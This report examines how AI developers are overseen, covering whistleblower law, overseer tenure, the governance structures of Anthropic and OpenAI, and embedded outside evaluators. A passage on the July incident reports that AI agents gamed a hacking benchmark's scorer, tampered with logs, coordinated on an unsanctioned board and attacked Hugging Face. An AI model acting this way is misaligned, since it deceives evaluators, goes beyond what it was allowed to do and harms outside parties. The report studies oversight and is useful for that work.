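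OpenAI replied on October 9 that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, which it announced the following month. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, which does not identify the information involved.

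The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers broke a rule or how serious any breach was. The researchers have not proved that their warnings led to their dismissal. The accounts could both be partly true if managers enforced a real rule more harshly against people who had become inconvenient.

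OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers and had earlier angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. No one independent of both sides publicly examined the evidence in either dispute.

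### When the law protects a whistleblower

Whistleblower laws protect only certain people from employer retaliation, and only for certain disclosures. Employees usually have to enforce these laws after losing their jobs. California's SB 53 has protections written for employees of AI developers. New York's RAISE Act has none of its own, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has had sponsors from both parties since May 2025 but will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

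| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Protected disclosures | Who may receive them | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
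| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Suspected lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific public danger | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, for listed companies | Employees, and some contractors' staff | Suspected fraud, or breaches of securities rules | Supervisors, federal agencies and Congress | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages |
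| AI Whistleblower Protection Act bill | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers from AI, and security weaknesses that could let someone steal it | Supervisors, federal agencies and Congress | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages |

SB 53 protects a narrow group. A software engineer who happens to find a dangerous log might not qualify, and neither would an embedded evaluator employed by another organization. California's older whistleblower law covers employees generally, but it mainly protects reports of broken laws, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal. SB 53 also helps by requiring the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel and pass reports to their directors at least every three months.

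In a case like the three researchers', SB 53 could protect their warnings to managers about monitoring if they reasonably believed that the problem posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It would not protect sharing information with METR, because outside evaluators are not among its permitted recipients. If a researcher showed that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. That standard is demanding, but it applies only after the employee has sued.

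The federal bill would be an improvement because it covers more people and offers reinstatement, but it would not protect disclosures to private evaluators. Congress could fix this by protecting disclosures to any evaluator that a developer has agreed to admit.

### Company secrets and classified information

Someone who discloses classified information can go to prison even if they only wanted to expose wrongdoing. The Espionage Act allows up to 10 years for each offense, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to five years and three months for sending a news website one classified report on Russian election hacking.

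Stealing company secrets can also carry up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. But when no foreign government is involved, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. A researcher who shows a safety log to an evaluator has no obvious economic motive. The more likely consequences are dismissal, the loss of valuable shares, and a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

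Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection does not cover posting the secret online or giving it to METR, and it may not cover reporting a danger that breaks no law.

An AI company employee runs a much smaller risk of prison than an intelligence officer, but the officer has a clearer place to take a secret. An inspector general and the intelligence committees can lawfully receive it, and their staff know how to handle it. An officer who suffers retaliation, though, generally cannot sue. An AI researcher can go to California's attorney general, whose office has no comparable experience with AI companies' secrets. An employee whose company does classified work for the Pentagon may have to follow both sets of rules.

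### Could a company offer firmer tenure than Congress?

*Slaughter* limits when Congress can protect officials from dismissal by the president, but it does not stop a company from limiting its own power to dismiss people. A developer could therefore promise its head of safety oversight a six-year term with dismissal only for cause, a protection Congress can no longer give an FTC commissioner.

Private employers already promise some workers that they won't be dismissed without cause. Private universities give professors tenure by contract, usually with a hearing before dismissal. In California, an employer that hires someone for a fixed term may normally end the contract early only for a willful breach of duty, habitual neglect or continued inability to do the work. So a fixed-term contract there would give an overseer some for-cause protection even if the contract did not mention cause.

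To give useful protection, the contract should define cause for dismissal narrowly enough that "breach of trust" alone would not qualify. For example, it could list deliberate disclosure to an unauthorized person, serious neglect and dishonesty. It should also state that asking for records, criticizing a product launch or speaking to an approved evaluator is never cause.

Someone independent of management would have to decide whether the company had proved its case. An arbitrator could do this in private, which would protect trade secrets, but the two sides should agree on a list of arbitrators before any dispute begins. The company would also have to keep paying the overseer until the arbitrator ruled, since an unpaid overseer may have to settle early.

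Pay alone would not protect the oversight, because a company could keep an overseer on full salary while denying them access to every system, much as Trump sidelined Atkinson by putting him on leave. The contract should preserve access during a dispute, except in emergencies. If the company suspected that an overseer was leaking model weights, it could block their access to the weights at once, ask for a ruling within days, and let a deputy continue the work.

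Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to tell each researcher in writing which rule they had broken, and then show an arbitrator the evidence. If it had proof of a serious leak, it would probably have won without making the secret public.

The biggest weakness is enforcement. Like the inspectors general, an overseer could win in court and still not return to work, because California law does not let courts force an employer to keep employing someone under a contract. The overseer would usually receive money instead. If the overseer earned $1 million a year and had four years left, the company would owe at most about $4 million in salary, which a rich developer could decide to pay to remove a troublesome overseer.

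An arbitration clause could let an arbitrator reinstate a dismissed overseer. Arbitrators often order reinstatement in unionized workplaces, but the company might challenge the order in court. A much larger payment for wrongful dismissal would also help if it went to someone other than the overseer, such as an outside safety organization. An overseer who stood to receive the money might want to be dismissed. Courts can refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a penalty, so the amount would have to be reasonable relative to the expected harm.

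When the president lawfully removes an inspector general, Congress receives the reasons, but a company and its dismissed overseer can agree on a payment and keep the reasons private. To prevent this, the overseer's contract could require the company to report any dismissal, with its reasons, to the full board and an outside evaluator. Managers could still weaken the position without dismissing anyone, by cutting its staff or moving important projects out of its remit.

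An overseer loses the constitutional advantage if it becomes too much like a government official. The board that regulates auditors of listed companies is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and struck down its members' double layer of protection from dismissal. If Congress created a similar body for AI, with federal appointees and power over developers, *Slaughter* would probably apply. A law that required a developer to protect its own overseer from dismissal would be easier to defend, because that person would use the company's authority and not the president's. States could also protect their own AI regulators, since the president does not control state officials.

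A private company can therefore legally give an overseer tenure, but a contract alone would mostly make dismissal slower and more expensive. That would still help when a few weeks matter, as in a dispute over whether to release a model. A developer has little reason to offer this protection unless investors, customers or the law require it. If management chose the overseer for being agreeable, that person may never oppose management strongly enough to risk dismissal.

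## Who appoints the overseers, and what a company charter can change

Even overseers with secure contracts may go easy on the people who chose them. Most government overseers of secret programs are chosen by someone other than the agency they watch. In companies, founders, investors and managers usually choose the overseers, but Anthropic and OpenAI have charters that give others part of that power. A charter is the founding document that sets out a corporation's purpose, its classes of shares and how its directors are chosen.

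### Election, confirmation and party balance

Voters choose the members of Congress, and party leaders decide which of them sit on the intelligence committees. The agencies have no formal say in either step.

A rule also keeps the two parties nearly equal on the Senate committee. The Congressional Research Service explains that a 2004 resolution cut the committee from 17 members to 15, eight from the majority and seven from the minority. It has since returned to 17 members, split nine to eight. A minority senator serves as vice chair, and the minority receives 40% of staff funding. With a one-seat margin, a single senator who breaks with the majority can change the result of a vote. Minority members can also hear the same secret briefings, so the majority cannot easily hide bad news to protect a president of its own party. The 9/11 Commission had recommended a one-seat margin, but the House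 committee did not adopt it.

The president nominates many inspectors general, subject to Senate confirmation. By law, the president must choose them for integrity and ability, without regard to party. Since 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee has reviewed nominees for civilian intelligence posts, which lets senators ask them in public whether they will give the committee the documents it requests. But at many smaller agencies, the head or board appoints the inspector general.

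Congress wrote a different party rule for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and the Federal Trade Commission, under which no more than three of each body's five members may belong to the same party. This limits how many seats the president's party can hold, but it doesn't require the president to fill the others. The dismissals of 2025 left the privacy board with one member and the FTC with only Republicans, and neither result broke the rule.

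### Party loyalty, sympathy and empty posts

Two investigations of Russian interference in the 2016 election show how much party loyalty can matter. The House Intelligence Committee had 13 Republicans and nine Democrats. Its Republicans ended the inquiry in March 2018 and approved a report that the Democrats opposed. The Senate committee, with its one-seat majority, continued until 2020 and approved its final volume by 14 votes to one. The smaller margin gave the Senate majority less room to act alone, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the Senate committee's two leaders also worked together much better.

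Members can also become too sympathetic to the agency they oversee. Before 1976, elected politicians sat on the armed services subcommittees that nominally supervised the CIA, but many in Congress came to see the subcommittees as too close to the agency, and some called their attitude "benign neglect". The Senate later limited service on its intelligence committee to eight years, partly to prevent such closeness, but dropped the limit in 2004 so that members could gain experience. Zegart's work on expertise suggests that inexperienced members depend on the agencies to explain secret programs, but long service may lead members to see problems as the agencies do.

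A confirmation rule is also useless if nobody is nominated. The State Department had no Senate-confirmed inspector general from January 2008 to September 2013. A former ambassador ran the office for most of that time, so a career diplomat was investigating the diplomatic service.

### How companies choose by default

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. The existing board normally proposes the candidates, who rarely face opponents, so the board has considerable influence over who joins it.

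Founders can keep control by holding shares with extra votes. According to Webull, a stock-trading platform, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board even if every other shareholder disagrees. In August 2026, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings but could not outvote Zuckerberg.

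Managers hire the safety staff, set their pay and often choose the outside evaluators. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve company safety frameworks they studied used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose much of its board. The trust holds a Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Those directors "together will constitute a majority" of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before listing its shares.

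Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise, TIME reported in 2024. The trustees now elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026). This keeps managers out of the formal choice, which is an improvement on the CIA before 1989, when the director picked the inspector general. But trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who annoys the others could soon lose the post.

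The trust's membership has changed almost completely. Two of the first trustees, Jason Matheny of RAND and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, have left. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. They serve with Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health.

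Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a professor of business ethics, wrote that the trust seemed well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to consider the loss of control over AI. thezvi similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic (2026) replies, in effect, that it wants a wide range of expertise and that the trustees are independent of its managers and investors. Trustees who mainly choose directors may not need to be AI specialists, but they need to recognize when the board lacks one.

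Anthropic's trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors. TIME reported that fundraising milestones would raise that to three of five by November 2024. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors formed a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

That majority lasted about five weeks, until Jay Kreps, another director the trust had appointed, left in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but had not done so by early October. The vacancy weakened oversight without any change in the rules, as did the vacancy in the State Department's inspector general post.

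The listing papers may limit the trust further. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-edited summary of news reports, describes a seventh director whom the trust nominates but can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee. The summary gets the founders' voting share slightly wrong, so its account of the seventh director needs caution. But thezvi, who read the filing closely, also treats one of the trust's seats as different from the others. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

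| Who chooses | Seven seats before the listing | Seven seats after the listing, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Four, one of them vacant | Three |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | None | One |
| Shareholders | Two by common shareholders, one by preferred investors | Three, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |

The seven co-founders hold their votes through Founder LLC. Each has one vote on how the LLC uses its 50.1% of the votes, so any four can decide. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that selling more shares to the public will not dilute this percentage. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the public shareholders. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, objected that shareholders would have no say in running the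 company and would have to trust the founders to do the right thing.

Anthropic's charter gives the trustees advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks.

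This notice requirement is much narrower than the intelligence agencies' duty to inform Congress, which also covers failures. A model's escape from a test environment would not obviously trigger the notice. The trustees may have to rely on the directors elected by the trust, who can inspect company records, to find out about such an event.

The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to elect directors willing to do it. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, neither of whom built his career in AI.

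Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust arrangement. The charter required the trust's consent to convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one. Loops inferred that any way around this requirement had to be in the agreement that governs the trust. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October, and Loops urged the company to release it.

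In the listing papers, power over the trust seems to have shifted toward people inside the company. By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Non-founder employees vote on certain protected matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

One good reason to have some override is that, without it, a few trustees whom no voter or shareholder elected could damage the company and nobody could correct them. Employees who have promised their shares to charity may also care more about safety than an investment fund would, but they work for the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check.

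The founders' special share will disappear once most of the founders have left, and the employees' voting shares will expire with it. The trust will then have much more power, and the board will split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Thezvi expects all this to happen well after the period when Anthropic thinks AI will change the world most.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Law professor Stavros Gadinis told La Nación, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that this might matter in a takeover. He said Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

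The same law does little to make directors act on safety. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that it gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue. Shareholders can sue, and in a listed company Delaware lets those holding $2 million in shares do so, a tiny stake in a company of Anthropic's size. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A shareholder would therefore struggle to prove that the board released a model too early.

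### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can remove them. This is a stronger formal power than Anthropic's trustees have, because it covers the whole board. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out.

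When the new structure took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, were also directors of the company. This overlap weakened the Foundation's power to dismiss company directors, because its board would mostly have been dismissing its own members. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares, so the money it can spend on charity rises and falls with the value of the business it oversees.

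The eighth director, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require OpenAI to take safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter doesn't vote on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.

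The committee's power to halt releases is close to the veto that internal overseers elsewhere lack, but outsiders can't judge how well it works. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Halting a release may also come too late to prevent harm. The July 2026 incidents involved unreleased models, so the committee would have needed to use its broader power over safety measures to prevent them.

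**The undertakings to two attorneys general.** State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the restructuring. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. The main commitments were:

- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
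- The company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.
- The safety committee keeps its power to halt a release.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI notifies the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

Neither document is a court order, so OpenAI would not automatically be in contempt of court if it broke a commitment. An attorney general would have to bring a case and prove the breach. Neither state's attorney general needs the company's permission to sue, and both are elected by voters, so OpenAI doesn't control who holds the office. Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 shows that he is willing to take the company to court.

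Elected officials can also relax what they agreed to. A critic quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should its structure make a stock market listing difficult. A new attorney general might care less about the agreement. Because these agreements are with the state, people outside government generally cannot enforce them.

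Bonta defended the agreement at the time as a way to protect OpenAI's charitable assets and put safety first. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the Foundation would not be independent of the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, thought the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, but might also have no practical effect. His view seems the most reasonable, because the terms are unusually strong but most of them depend on directors being willing to challenge a company they also help run.

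### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had already shown that a board could lawfully dismiss a chief executive and still fail to make the dismissal last. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the business, and its members had no duty to increase profits for investors. A majority could remove the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

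On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who had voted to remove Sam Altman, gave some of the reasons in 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, said he was disappointed that she was still raising these issues and pointed to the outside review of Altman's removal.

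Pressure from three groups reversed the decision within five days:

- Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him.
- More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many owned equity in a company worth over $80 billion, and its collapse would have cost them a great deal.
- Venture capital investors pressed the board to bring Altman back.

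Ilya Sutskever, who had sent the other directors his long memo about Altman's honesty and voted to dismiss him, also signed the employees' letter. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, all but Adam D'Angelo then left the board.

The directors controlled who held the title of chief executive, but not the money, the computers or the staff. A congressional committee that angers the CIA doesn't risk nearly all the agency's officers moving to a competitor the next week. The directors also made it harder to win employees' support by not explaining what Altman had hidden, which left employees with a vague accusation against a leader they knew.

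WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal and found that the board had the authority to dismiss him but was not required to. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

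A hearing would have been fairer and might have given the directors a documented case to show the staff. It would also have given Altman time to organize the people who brought him back. The review has a limit, since the board that took over after his return commissioned it through a committee.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel that weekend whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the events made him feel that Anthropic's structure was the right approach. The structure makes a sudden dismissal less likely, because the trustees must act through the directors they elect. But if thezvi has read the listing papers correctly, the structure also gives the founders and employees a formal way to do what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could still threaten to resign too.

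Toner and Tasha McCauley, who also voted to dismiss Altman, concluded in 2024 that companies could not reliably regulate themselves under pressure from such large profits, and that governments had to play an active role. They had an interest in explaining their defeat this way, but their experience is the best evidence available because no other board of a leading AI developer is known to have used its full power against management.

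### Which supports a charter can create

A Delaware charter can give a named body some of the powers that a board of directors normally holds. The table shows how extensive those powers could be.

| Support | What a charter could create | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Control of money | A veto over budgets, large training runs or releases | A hold on investors, customers or staff who want to leave |
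| Subpoena | Access to company records, and a duty on staff to cooperate | Power over former employees and suppliers, or testimony under oath |
| Penalties for lying | Grounds to dismiss an executive who deceives the overseer | A criminal offense |
| Protection from dismissal | Fixed terms for directors, with removal only for cause | A guarantee that a dismissed employee returns to work |
| Independent appointment | Directors elected by an outside body | A guarantee that this body fills its seats or chooses people who will object |

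A company charter can do more about how overseers are appointed than about any other part of oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their charters for this, but their arrangements for money, records and honesty are much less developed. Without any new law, founders and investors could agree to create a safety body with the power to approve training runs and question any employee.

A Delaware corporation can normally amend its charter, including to undo earlier commitments, if the board proposes the change and a majority of the votes approve it. Holders of a special class of shares usually get a separate vote when a change would harm their rights, and a charter can require a larger majority or a particular body's consent for amendments. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and loops expected another amendment just before the listing.

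Congress can also repeal the laws that protect government overseers, but both chambers have to pass the bill, usually in public, and the agency being watched has no vote. A company could copy part of this with a charter that bars any cut to the overseers' powers without their consent and requires the company to publish any proposed cut several months before the vote. OpenAI's duty to notify two attorneys general is a step in this direction, although notice alone doesn't let them block a change.

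A charter that strictly bars changes without the overseers' consent would also protect a badly designed body or a trustee who had stopped doing the job. To allow for this, the charter could let a court approve a change that the overseers refused. Founders are most likely to accept such limits early, before they know which decision an overseer will try to stop.

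## What contracts with outside evaluators can supply

A contract could give an outside evaluator rights that founders and managers cannot revoke on their own, because a company can amend its own charter but needs the other side's agreement to amend a contract. The hard part is getting the company to sign, since a developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can choose another evaluator or use none.

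METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had little power to make demands in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let it read the raw text of the model's reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account of the results.

### Six days inside OpenAI

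OpenAI gave outsiders more access after its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits.

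Within four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They then spent days trying to trick the scorer, the program that grades the test, into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If they are right, securing the answers would not have prevented it.

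The investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they were due to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. An inspector general could have demanded the missing transcripts, but the investigators had to rely on OpenAI to supply them.

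They could not check everything. OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to 13, and there was far too much material for three people to read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later remark that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A subpoena would not have solved another problem he described, which is that researchers lack good methods for understanding what many agents are doing together.

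Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, but they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They also admitted that their drafting and redactions were influenced by a wider worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its report even if the developer makes no threat.

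### The September pledges and Anthropic's first choice

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

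Employee-like access would be a big change from testing a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

Anthropic announced on September 18 that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

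Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. On the day Anthropic chose Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wanted to rule out firms with "other significant commercial business" with a frontier developer, and Accenture has such business. Vouching for a dangerous model would damage Accenture's reputation, so it has a reason to be careful. But it also sells services built on Claude, and a harsh report could hurt those sales.

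METR avoids this conflict by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people understand these models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know each other, so rules about payment can't remove every conflict.

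### The October dispute over publication

Reuters' sources said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

These fears are reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. However, the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, can be the evidence a reader needs to judge the risk.

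By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports at first. If Faculty is one of those firms, Anthropic can approve the reports of the evaluator it is paying. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

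A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with several organizations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on November 16. The commentator Zvi reproduces much of the company's post, and two of the evaluators published their terms. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

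| Evaluator | Length | Subject | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | People on an approved list; others once OpenAI knows | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
| METR | Unclear; the first phase covers one training run | Misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Whatever the two sides agree | Findings, after redaction |
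| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | One report, after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Some findings as the work proceeds |

METR has some freedom to choose what it investigates, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. METR had proposed a much broader survey in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to less. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

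Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an overseer, because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand and fix their models. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

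Transluce published the most detailed terms. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about unreleased models, the kind involved in the July incidents.

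The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. This may be the most useful term in any of the four agreements, because it lets an evaluator with no authority of its own give evidence to a body that can halt a release.

### How an employee's warning reaches the public

Apollo Research works under two unusual rules, an approved-contact list and an attestation rule. Suppose an engineer knows that a system for monitoring AI agents was switched off for a weekend.

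1. If the engineer is on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo can talk to her. If she is not and she contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list.
2. Apollo can't publish what she says on her word alone.
3. It can publish the information if it establishes the same fact independently, for example from the monitoring records.
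4. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, which is a formal statement confirming the information.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it still can't publish what the engineer told it.
6. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the draft, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

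The attestation rule has some merit because it keeps office rumors out of a public report and makes the company commit to a factual claim. If the attestation turned out to be false, California could treat it as a misleading statement about AI risk.

The contact list is harder to defend, because an engineer who is not on it cannot speak to Apollo without her employer finding out. By contrast, an inspector general usually must not name an employee who complains unless that person consents or the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. OpenAI's staff also know that the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders.

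### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, who called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

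OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

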